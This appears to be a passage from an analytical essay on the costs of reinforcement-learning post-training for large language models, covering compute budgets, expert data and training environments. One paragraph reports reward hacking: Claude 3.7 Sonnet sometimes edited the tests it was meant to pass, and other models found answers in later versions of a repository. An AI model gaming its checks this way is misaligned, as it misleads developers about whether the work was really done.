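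The predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all the tests, but much less so for programming and planning, where scores rose and fell unpredictably during training. In the ScaleRL study, Khatri and colleagues predicted scores on held-back problems from the training collection. Cheng and colleagues set a harder test by using separate benchmarks, some of them in subjects on which they had not trained the model. A buyer usually cares about this second kind of prediction.

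The continued training took total compute to nearly twice the amount behind the fits, and that is too short a distance to separate the two curves reliably. Take an S-curve with B = 1 and the straight line that touches it at the midpoint:

| Compute | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Cmid | 50% of the gain | 50% |
| 2 × Cmid | 67% | 67% |
| 10 × Cmid | 91% | 108% |
| 100 × Cmid | 99% | 165% |

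The two formulas differ by less than one percentage point at twice the compute and diverge only at higher compute. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of training, that both formulas approximate the same process well over a limited range. A close fit over that range is therefore weak evidence that a ceiling exists, and even weaker evidence of how high it is.

Khatri and colleagues tested the ScaleRL predictions at only twice the fitted compute for the 8-billion-parameter runs, and for Scout they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. The chess team calculated the best ways to divide budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOP without training models at that scale. A frontier lab may spend over a thousand times as much on a final RL run as DeepSeek spent on R1, and none of these experiments can show how much of that spending brings little improvement. The curves are more useful to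 a small team with a run under way, because the team can fit one to its own scores and judge whether doubling the run is worth the money.

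## Full-scale reinforcement learning by Chinese open-weight labs

Several Chinese companies train and release open-weight models much larger than those in the university replications, on budgets far below OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Their technical reports are the best public evidence of what RL on a large model costs outside the richest labs. MiniMax gives the clearest figure, $534,700 for one complete RL run.

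### MiniMax-M1

In June 2025, MiniMax released M1, which has 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active per token. According to its technical report, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the RL took three weeks on 512 rented H800s. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours at $2.07 each, or 1.75 times as many hours as DeepSeek used for R1. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $707,000.

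The training problems included nearly 50,000 in mathematics, 53,000 logic puzzles that MiniMax generated by program, 30,000 in competitive programming and several thousand repairs to real code. Another 25,000 were general questions that needed a model as grader. The result was a little better than R1 overall, and worse than the update to R1 that DeepSeek had released a few weeks earlier (all figures are percentages):

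| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | MiniMax-M1 | Updated R1 | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 70.0 | 81.0 | 83.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2 | 56.0 | 57.6 | 69.1 |

MiniMax kept the run cheap partly through the model's design. Ordinary attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of an answer quadruples the attention computation. Seven of every eight layers in M1 use a variant whose computation grows only in proportion to length. By MiniMax's calculation, M1 uses about a quarter of the FLOPs that R1 does to generate 100,000 tokens. The other saving came from CISPO, the loss function that Khatri and colleagues later adopted. In MiniMax's own test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's score in half as many steps.

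MiniMax had trouble getting this to work. At first the reward did not rise, which the team traced to the numerical mismatch between the generating and training software. The standard settings of the optimizer, which applies the updates, could also stop the model from learning. Some answers repeated endlessly, so MiniMax cut off any answer once 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 99%. When the team raised the length limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, long answers ended in gibberish until the team changed the loss again. The extra length then added 2.7 points on AIME 2024 and 0.4 on SWE-bench Verified. The $534,700 is the price of a full run and probably leaves out most of the failed attempts.

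The price of M1's RL leaves out the training that came before it. MiniMax had first continued pretraining its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, on another 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them from science, code, books and other reasoning-heavy text, and it gave no price for this. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the extra pretraining took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour and the 15% to 35% utilization that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, it would have cost $3.3 million to $7.7 million, or 6 to 14 times the price of the RL. A Fortune (2025) headline called M1 200 times less expensive to train than GPT-4, but that compares one stage of M1's training with all of GPT-4's.

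So a group that downloaded MiniMax-Text-01 and had $534,700 could have run the same RL but not made M1, because its starting model would have been trained on much less mathematics and code.

### DeepSeek's budget after R1

DeepSeek has published cost figures for longer than MiniMax, but its figures have become less precise. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining V3 and 5,000 for post-training, about 0.2% of the pretraining figure. A year later, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company said only that the post-training budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining.

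V3.2 descends from V3 and is the same size, so V3's figures can be used for a rough cost estimate. If "pretraining" means V3's 2,664,000 GPU-hours, 10% is 266,000 hours, or $533,000 at $2 an hour, almost exactly what MiniMax paid. DeepSeek may also have counted V3's context extension and the 946 billion tokens it used to teach V3.2 a more efficient form of attention. If so, the minimum is about 295,000 hours, or $590,000. The actual cost could be much higher, since "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 30%.

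On the lower figure, DeepSeek used at least 1.8 times as much compute for V3.2's post-training as for R1's. OpenAI's tenfold increase between o1 and o3 was much larger. Even so, V3.2 solved 73.1% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for V3, 49.2% for R1 and 74.9% for GPT-5. DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering for R1. For V3.2, it built 24,667 coding tasks from public repositories and trained the model on them with RL, along with about 60,000 other agent tasks. Some of the gain must come from the additional pretraining and from the software DeepSeek wrapped around the model for the test, but 24 points over R1 is a large gain for this much compute on a model of the same size.

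V3.2 did worse on other tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it scored 25.1%, compared with 37.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On MCP-Mark, a test of using unfamiliar tools, it scored 38.0%, compared with 50.9% for GPT-5.

DeepSeek itself thought the budget was too small. It listed insufficient post-training compute as one of three reasons open models were falling further behind closed ones on complex tasks, along with slow attention on long texts and weak generalization in agents. It also reported that scores had risen steadily over several months as it extended the RL budget, and it expected further gains from more compute. DeepSeek ran these experiments itself, but it was also changing its tasks and methods during those months, so the correlation doesn't show how much the compute alone contributed.

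### Training a specialist for each field

DeepSeek split V3.2's RL budget across several runs. It made copies of the base model and trained each as a specialist with its own large-scale RL. The specialists covered six main fields (mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding agents and search agents), as well as writing and general questions. They then generated training examples for the final model. After fine-tuning on these examples, the final model was only slightly worse than each specialist in that specialist's field. A last stage of RL on a mixture of tasks closed most of the gap. DeepSeek mixed the tasks because a model that trains on one field after another tends to forget the earlier ones.

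Other labs also train specialist models. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), the video company Kuaishou trained five for its coding model, running tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. DeepSeek trained more than ten for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and replaced the final mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation, which merged the specialists.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, adopted this arrangement more gradually. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a single joint RL stage in which the model trained in real and simulated environments. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) then describes RL on text and images together. For K3, released in July 2026, Moonshot trained nine models with RL and distilled them into one.

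The nine models cover three domains (general, agentic and coding) at three levels of reasoning effort. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a newsletter's summary of the technical report, Moonshot created these levels by setting a token budget for each problem and giving the model a reward of −1 if it exceeded that budget. Training started with the largest budget, which Moonshot then reduced in steps to produce the lower-effort models.

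Specialists make a large RL program easier to manage because teams can work on different fields at the same time and a failed run spoils only one specialist. A small group may also benefit, since it can train a specialist for only the field it needs. If V3.2's specialists used half of the minimum budget, split equally among the eight fields, each took about 17,000 GPU-hours and cost about $33,000. Mathematics probably cost less and the agent fields more.

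### Fewer prices in 2026

The models grew much larger in 2026, without a matching increase in public cost figures. V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. The V4 report describes in detail the specialists, graders and merging used in post-training, but does not give the GPU-hours or the cost. At the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, pretraining V4-Pro would have taken about 7.9 million H800-hours. If post-training again used 10% as many hours as pretraining, it cost about $1.6 million at $2 an hour. The share may well have been larger, given what DeepSeek had written a few months earlier about the benefits of more RL.

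K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active (*Kimi K3*, 2026). According to the newsletter's summary, an RL experiment with million-token contexts fits on a few hundred GPUs, and training and evaluation together created 51.2 million sandboxes. For comparison, R1-Zero generated 5.3 million answers.

The sandbox count allows a very crude cost estimate. The Berkeley run cost about 0.7 cents per answer with a 14-billion-parameter model. If cost rises in proportion to active parameters, an equally long answer from K3 costs about 5 cents, and one answer for each of the 51.2 million sandboxes would cost $2.7 million in total. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It may be too low because attempts at agent tasks usually run longer than answers to mathematics problems, or too high because many of the sandboxes served only for testing or for scoring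 finished work.

| Model | Released | What the developer disclosed about post-training | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 5,000 GPU-hours | $10,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 147,000 GPU-hours | $294,000 |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | $534,700 for RL; 512 GPUs for three weeks | $516,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | more than 10% of pretraining cost | at least $533,000 |
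| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | method, with no price | $1.6 million if the share stayed at 10% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 51.2 million sandboxes, including evaluation | perhaps $2.7 million |

The last two rows are guesses, so the public record supports an estimate of roughly half a million dollars for serious RL on a large model in 2025, but no particular figure for 2026. If the guesses are even roughly right, these labs' RL runs cost a few million dollars each, compared with the hundreds of millions estimated earlier for OpenAI and Anthropic.

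When K3 came out, its scores were close to those of the best closed models. It scored 57.1 on an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis's independent index, behind Claude Fable 5 at 59.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 58.9, according to the newsletter's summary. It trailed both by wide margins on research-level reasoning. Its pretraining was also much larger than that of earlier open models, so the scores do not show that modest RL was enough by itself.

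### M1's price with the overhead included

M1's RL run cost about half a million dollars, a moderate sum for a company and one that many universities could raise for a project they cared about. That figure covers only one run, which accounted for 0.4% of the $141 million its developer spent on research compute in a year.

Denain and Wu took the $141 million figure from MiniMax's filings for its stock-market listing, which cover the last quarter of 2024 and the first three quarters of 2025. MiniMax spent 22.6% of that, about $32 million, on final training runs. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, spent 12.3% of its $216 million, about $27 million, on final training runs between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

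If M1 carried an average share of MiniMax's overhead, dividing its cost by 0.226 gives the cost with overhead included. Staff would add about a third to that, based on MiniMax's 2025 spending.

| What the price includes | RL only | RL and the extra pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| The final run | $0.53 million | about $5.2 million |
| Experiments and other research compute | $2.4 million | about $23 million |
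| Staff as well | $3.2 million | about $31 million |

The right-hand column assumes 25% utilization for the extra pretraining. With Denain and Wu's full utilization range, the last figure is between $23 million and $49 million.

The overhead factor is the weakest part of this calculation. It is a company-wide average that includes video and speech models, and leaving the Hailuo video models out of the final runs would roughly double it. RL on a finished base model may need less exploration than designing a new architecture, or it may need more because the theory is less developed. A lab can also use what it learns from one model's experiments for the next, so attributing all of them to M1 would overstate its cost. I trust the range of $2 million to $4 million for the RL and its experiments more than any single number in the table.

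MiniMax's published price is accurate for a second run by the same team with the same recipe. Anyone else would pay between that price and the full cost, depending on how much they can copy.

### What a small group can copy

A sparse model uses only part of its parameters for each token, and this is the easiest compute saving to copy because it comes with the weights. V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token, while V3.2 uses 37 billion. In DeepSeek's tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat that of V3.2 on most benchmarks. RL on V4-Flash should take about a third as many FLOPs per token as on V3.2, and an even smaller fraction on very long texts.

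The chips must still hold all the parameters. Conventional training needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. V4-Flash therefore needs 4.5 terabytes, or 57 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, plus memory for the text. V4-Pro would need 320 of these GPUs and K3 about 560. Newer chips hold more, and a group can avoid most of this memory use by freezing the model and training a small set of added weights. But sparse models have reduced the computation needed for training much more than they have reduced the size of the cluster.

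Published recipes help other labs avoid failed runs, and working out the same fixes independently could cost more than the final run. A group that reads MiniMax's report knows to compute the last layer at higher precision and not to rely on the optimizer's default settings. DeepSeek describes a problem specific to sparse models, in which the generation and training software may send the same token through different parts of the network, so the update changes parameters that played no part in producing the answer. DeepSeek records the route during generation and reuses it in training, which it found crucial for stability.

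A group that applies a published recipe to a new base model should still expect to pay for several runs. The American project behind *Olmo 3* (2025), which releases its data and code as well as its weights, ran each stage of post-training several times with different settings. Its developers explain that theory, especially for RL, is too undeveloped to predict the best settings for a given base model.

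Training code is the third saving, but the labs release only part of it. Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that AgentENV, the sandbox system behind K3's RL, is available under the permissive MIT license. It can save an agent's whole virtual machine in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49, which matters because the sandbox may spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model to write. But the repository contains no RL code. Moonshot also published fast software for running K3's new form of attention, but not the part that computes training updates. A group that wants to train K3 has to write that part or use other code, which will probably be slower.

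Staff are harder to copy. MiniMax has fewer than 400 employees, about three-quarters of them in research and development, according to Dolphin Research. That is small for an AI company but many times the size of a typical university group, and these people have already debugged large runs together. MiniMax and Z.ai could also afford to lose money. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* puts their expenses at two to three times their revenues.

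GPU clusters are hard for everyone to secure. A group can rent 512 GPUs for three weeks if it finds a provider with that many free, but it can't easily keep them for the months of experiments before a final run. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot itself ran short of chips after K3's launch and had to pause new subscriptions.

Past experiments are the hardest to replace, because reports mostly describe what worked. MiniMax has records of the runs that failed, the problems that proved too easy and the graders its models learned to exploit. It also has a working pipeline for trying the next idea. Copying also takes time. Epoch AI points out that a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leading labs kept improving.

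## Spending on expert data and training environments

A group that copies a published RL recipe still needs tasks to train on. It can download math problems, as the Berkeley group did with its 48,000. At $200 each, which is at the low end of what labs pay for agent tasks, those problems would have cost $9.6 million, more than 800 times the cost of the computing.

### What makes a task worth training on

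Barber and Denain, in a newsletter post for Epoch AI, asked 18 people at environment start-ups, frontier labs and smaller AI developers how this market works. Several wanted a model to solve a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a model has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but only 28% in 16. A group that can run only 16 attempts per task therefore needs easier tasks. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a second person has to check by trying to solve it without seeing the answer.

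Tasks also become less useful for training as models improve. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Jerry Wu runs Halluminate, a start-up that sells environments for financial work. He estimates that the environments' complexity has to double every six to eight months to keep frontier models learning (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Wu profits from this turnover, but the need for harder tasks does follow from how RL works. A group with a weaker model could still train it on tasks that frontier models have outgrown, if the owners released them.

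Even a small set of good tasks can take a lot of work to find. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs for one stage of RL on Qwen3. Patel and Kourabi (2025) point out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that each question had to be new to the model, as hard as possible but still within its ability, and part of a broad mix of subjects. Testing candidate questions against those requirements means running the model on them repeatedly.

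The interviewees' main concern was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests it was supposed to pass instead of fixing the code. Other models have found the answer in later versions of the same repository. Designers often discover a loophole only after a model has used it, so they have to revise a check many times before they can trust it.

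A legal memo or medical advice may have no automatic check. Specialists then write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid, and a language model grades each attempt against it. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for HealthBench, its test of medical answers. Rubrics can also supply rewards for RL, but the developer then pays for the specialists' time and for running a grading model on every attempt.

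### A software task

The cheapest coding tasks come from work programmers have already done. Kourabi and Patel describe how the SWE-rebench project automatically turned public code into tasks, and they expect the labs do the same.

The project started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to code) from 30,000 repositories. It kept those that programmers had accepted, that described the problem well, and that added or changed tests. A language model then read each repository's files and wrote instructions for installing the software. The system ran the tests with and without the programmer's fix. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failing test passed after it, and every test that had already passed still did. That left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original pull requests.

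In training, the model gets a description of the problem and the repository as it was before the fix, and earns a reward if the tests pass. DeepSeek took its 24,667 coding tasks for V3.2 from GitHub too. Buying that many at $200 to $2,000 each, the usual range in Barber and Denain's interviews, would have cost $4.9 million to $49 million. V3.2's post-training compute cost at least $533,000, so buying the tasks could have cost many times as much as the compute.

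Labs still pay for coding tasks because public pull requests don't cover some of an engineer's work, such as following a discussion in Slack, working through a list of open issues, or choosing the better of two designs that both pass the tests. Private code is in such demand that, Kourabi and Patel believe, companies are buying defunct start-ups for their repositories. An especially complex task can cost as much as $20,000. Exclusive tasks cost four or five times as much as those the seller can also offer to other labs.

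Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that these prices make sense because a poor task wastes the compute spent on it. They assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per training run. A lab that uses the task in five runs spends $2,400 on compute, so saving a few hundred dollars on the task can waste more money than it saves. They predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

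All three work at Mechanize, which sells such environments, and their figure is probably too high. They say DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question for R1, but DeepSeek reports using 16 for R1-Zero. With 16 attempts, the compute cost falls to $600 per task over five runs. The $15 is also the retail price of Grok 4. That is a fair measure for a lab that could have sold the same computing to customers, but not for a team running a small open model on rented chips.

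If their reasoning is right, it suggests that small actors should use cheap tasks. The Berkeley group spent about 24 cents of compute per mathematics problem, so a mediocre task wastes little money, and paying for more training might help more than paying for better tasks.

### A professional task

Developers of professional tasks have to simulate the workplace as well as write the problem. Halluminate's August 2026 benchmark simulates the checks a buyer makes before acquiring a company. Practicing deal professionals wrote and reviewed its 88 tasks, basing them on anonymized private-equity transactions. In one task, the model has to mark up changes to a contract document using 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings. The terms change during the task, so the model has to find the latest instructions. It also has to leave the rest of the document unchanged.

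Halluminate tested seven frontier models, and the best averaged 51%. The models left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis or relied on outdated information. Halluminate finds such failures, builds training environments around them and sells these environments to four of the five leading American labs with closed models.

The experts who write such tasks often come through a staffing company such as Mercor or Surge AI. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, Mercor uses an AI avatar to interview candidates on video and claims to accept 1% to 2% of them. Contractors then design tasks, write model answers, specify how to score them and sometimes grade attempts themselves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that managing these people is harder than finding them, partly because contractors may use a language model to do the work. Pressure to cut costs can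 also hurt quality. One contractor told Bianet that her client had sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for anything that took longer.

Halluminate's price per task is not public, but hourly pay indicates the likely cost of such work. Mercor pays an average of $111 an hour, and $60 to $180 for finance experts, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on the company's advertisements. Surge has advertised $300 to $500 an hour for investment bankers and management consultants, according to Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, so a lab pays roughly $167 for an average hour of their time. At that rate, $2,000 buys about 12 hours of expert work, or little more than three hours from a banker paid $400 an hour, with the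 same markup. Writing, solving and reviewing a task with 160 files must take longer than that, so the task probably costs well over $2,000.

The software is an additional cost. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. The Slack copy would add $1,000 per task if it were used for 300 tasks, but $15,000 per task for a group that wanted only 20.

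### Does data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that human data cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. They divided the combined revenue of major data companies, including Scale AI, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, by the computing cost of the final training runs for six models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

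The two totals cover different spending. The revenue total covers every customer and use, including evaluation, data for experiments and work for companies outside the six. Scale AI, for example, built its business on labeling for self-driving cars. The compute total leaves out experiments and failed runs. Denain and Wu's figures imply that research compute costs roughly four to ten times as much as the final runs. Applying that range to Zhu and Kang's ratio would put data at roughly 30% to 80% of research compute. These differences inflate the ratio of data spending to compute spending, but vendors' revenue also excludes what labs spend on their own data teams, which lowers it.

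The revenue figures themselves are uncertain:

| Company | Period | Reported revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million, or over $1.4 billion |
| Surge AI | 2024 | $1.2 billion |
| Surge AI | 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| Mercor | 2025 | about $360 million |
| Mercor | first half of 2026 | $614 million |

Scale's lower figure comes from Bloomberg, as quoted by Zhu and Kang, and its higher figure comes from Kourabi and Patel. Surge's 2024 figure comes from Dataconomy (2025). Its 2025 figure comes from Moreau (2026), *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, and rests on thinner evidence. Mercor's half-year revenue comes from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That revenue was 70% above Mercor's total for all of 2025, which gives the figure in the fourth row.

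In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent more on compute than the two largest data companies, Scale and Surge, took in from all their customers. Scale and Surge had combined revenue of $2.1 billion to $2.6 billion, and Mercor was still tiny. OpenAI and Anthropic spent an estimated $0.8 billion to $1.05 billion on compute in the first quarter, or at least $3.2 billion a year even without growth, though some of that compute was used to serve customers.

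The gap between spending on compute and spending on data was wider in 2026. Makers of foundation models provided 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year, or about $560 million. That is 6% of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic alone spent on compute in the same months. Even if the whole data market were five times as large as Mercor's share, it would be less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill. Compute therefore almost certainly costs the frontier labs more than bought data.

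Zhu and Kang also claim that spending on data grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, largely because of Mercor. This can't be right for the market as a whole, because it would imply combined revenue of only about $24 million to $30 million in 2023. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, also puts Mercor's annualized revenue at just $34.6 million at the end of 2024.

Two of their case studies are closer to a small actor's position. They price MiniMax-M1's roughly 140,000 RL samples at $100 each, for a total of $14 million, or 28 times the cost of compute. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they estimate that 600 examples cost $60,000, compared with $360 for compute. They argue that data would still cost more than compute even if their price per example were ten times too high.

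The $100 price could be wrong by much more than that. It is a guess at what a person would charge to write each problem, but MiniMax generated 53,000 of its problems with a program, at almost no cost per problem, and anyone can find competition mathematics online. The guess is therefore a poor guide to what MiniMax paid. A team that needs unpublished tasks would pay something like that price, though, and its computing is cheap. Zhu and Kang's conclusion therefore fits a small team entering a new field better than the frontier labs it was meant to describe.

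### What the labs spend on environments

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. News sites have often repeated the figure, but it was a budget under discussion, not money spent. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (January 2026), the investor Wing VC estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected that to grow three- to fivefold in 2026. If spending started at $50 million, it would reach $150 million to $250 million.

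Reported contract sizes imply total spending closer to the lower estimate. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, and Barber and Denain heard of contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter. Twelve seven-figure contracts, at $1 million to $10 million a quarter each, would total $48 million to $480 million a year. The $1 billion estimate might still be accurate if it includes the cost of Anthropic's own engineers, specialists' pay or the machines that run the environments.

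OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030, according to ForkLog. Barber and Denain estimate its research compute spending at around $19 billion for 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, so the planned spending on experts and environments for 2025 was about a tenth of research compute spending that year. Kourabi and Patel think OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic, though it buys from fewer vendors. OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost only $6 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

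Scale AI's figures show demand moving toward RL. The company said in February 2026 that over half of its training work involves RL. It has also announced that nearly half of its new data-training projects involve RL environments. The two figures are compatible because a project can use RL without a simulated workplace. Neither statement includes an amount of money.

Chetan Rane, who made the February statement, also told Kantrowitz that RL generalizes only to some extent and has "fundamental limitations". If he is right, a developer that wants its model to do accounting and law has to pay for training tasks in both fields. He expects labs' models to diverge as each lab chooses which fields to train for.

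Spending kept growing through 2026. Mercor's annualized revenue reached $2 billion in June, and Sacra estimates $3 billion at the end of October. An annualized figure multiplies a recent month by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is well above what the company earned over the past year. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Mercor does not keep most of its revenue, as its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*, a Chinese summary of the same financial documents.

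Wu told Fortune that Halluminate's annualized revenue has passed the mid-eight figures, which is perhaps $50 million for a company of nine people. The price of a good environment evidently includes a large premium for knowing how to build one, and competition could reduce that premium. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic supports many small vendors partly to drive prices down.

### What poorer actors can use instead

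The largest effort to share environments is the Environments Hub, run by the start-up Prime Intellect, which makes its money by renting out computing power. Anyone can download tasks from the hub, together with the software that runs and scores them. In the conference talk *RL Environments at Scale*, Brown (2025) described how Prime Intellect post-trained a model of more than 100 billion parameters on 500 GPUs. So the open tools work on large models, although most of the hub's likely users could not afford a cluster of that size.

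Good training environments are harder to share than software. Prime Intellect has paid outside developers to adapt well-known benchmarks and textbook questions, among other things. Training on a benchmark makes it useless for measuring the trained model, and a strong new open-weight model may already have trained on the same questions. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many copied websites are buggy and useless for training. The best environments mostly stay private because labs pay extra for exclusive use.

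A company with a moderate budget can buy non-exclusive training environments. Kourabi and Patel think Surge sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to RL environments was very important for Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. If so, compute figures alone understate what the Chinese labs paid for their models. Chinese investors are trying to build cheaper local suppliers. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor also wants Chinese developers as customers.

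Language models can also create tasks. SWE-smith, for example, breaks working code by having a model add subtle errors, reversing earlier fixes, removing loops or combining several small bugs into a larger one. It keeps a change as a task only if at least one existing test then fails. This can produce many tasks from one repository, while SWE-rebench is limited to suitable fixes that programmers have already made. However, artificial bugs may differ from the ones people make, and Erdil and colleagues warn that mass-produced tasks tend to resemble one another and give a weaker training signal. Combining artificial bugs with real fixes from the same repositories should help.

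Models can write rubrics too, but the labs still mostly use human ones. A model that doesn't know what a good merger analysis looks like will write a poor rubric for it, and then reward attempts that satisfy it. A company with its own users has better material for building tasks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can use what people ask for and which answers they accept.

Checks are the part a small group can most easily improve by itself. Before the main run, it can have an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of its model, attempt each task many times. The group can then read the highest-scoring attempts and close any loopholes they reveal. At the Berkeley run's 0.7 cents per answer, 10,000 attempts cost about $70, but reading them costs far more. An earlier checkpoint finds only the loopholes within its ability, and RL will produce a more capable model that searches harder, so the group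 would have to repeat the exercise during training. For essays or legal advice, someone would still need to know which high scores were undeserved.

### Tasks that cannot be repeated

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that a reliable check is of little use if a model can attempt the task only once. Models learn so little from each attempt, he says, that they need thousands, all starting from the same situation. He calls a task "grindable" if many copies of the model can attempt it in parallel in a simulator that resets exactly.

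Code meets this condition because a developer can copy a repository a thousand times. Online shopping doesn't, because Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout, even though it's easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. Patel thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding. A developer can avoid being blocked by building a copy of the shop, and Patel expects that to become much cheaper once models can write accurate copies.

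No such copy exists for starting a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election. The result may take years, other people react, and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed. The labs hope that practice on enough simulated tasks will produce general skills that carry over to these fields. Patel doubts this will happen but calls the question open. He acknowledges that his evidence from computer use is mixed, because pretraining data contains fewer good images than text and video quickly fills a model's context.

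Training costs more when each attempt uses real materials, as in laboratory biology. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. An AI lab might have a model attempt one coding task 64 times. The same number of biology experiments at $500 each would cost $32,000, and some experiments take days. Existing data can replace some of this work. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its protein-structure model, on about 170,000 examples from the Protein Data Bank, which other groups can also use.

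| Field | Where tasks come from | Cost to a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming contests | public collections, or a program | almost nothing per task |
| Repairing code | public repositories, or bugs added by a model | mostly computing |
| Websites and office software | copies of the software | $20,000 to $300,000 per copy, plus tasks |
| Finance, law and medicine | specialists, who also write the rubrics | hundreds to thousands of dollars per task |
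| Laboratory science | databases, or new experiments | low for existing data; hundreds to thousands of dollars per new attempt |
| Business, litigation and politics | events that nobody can rerun | no price buys repeated attempts |

Mathematics is the cheapest field, but an environment founder told Barber and Denain that it transfers less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for it might be shrinking. Code repair is the best value in the table because employers pay for the skill and the training tasks cost almost nothing. A thousand professional tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost $200,000 to $2 million before any training, about 17 to 170 times the Berkeley run's computing cost.

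## Why training agents on long tasks costs more than training on mathematics

A code-repair task costs almost nothing to make from a public repository, but a model needs far longer to attempt it than to answer a mathematics question. In his November 2026 talk, Lambert showed a chart from Microsoft AI, the company's model-building division, covering a million rollouts from one day of a production RL run:

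| Type of problem | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions; questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A turn is one message from the model, often a command whose output the model then reads. The median software attempt took 13 times as long as the median mathematics answer.

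### Clock time and chip time

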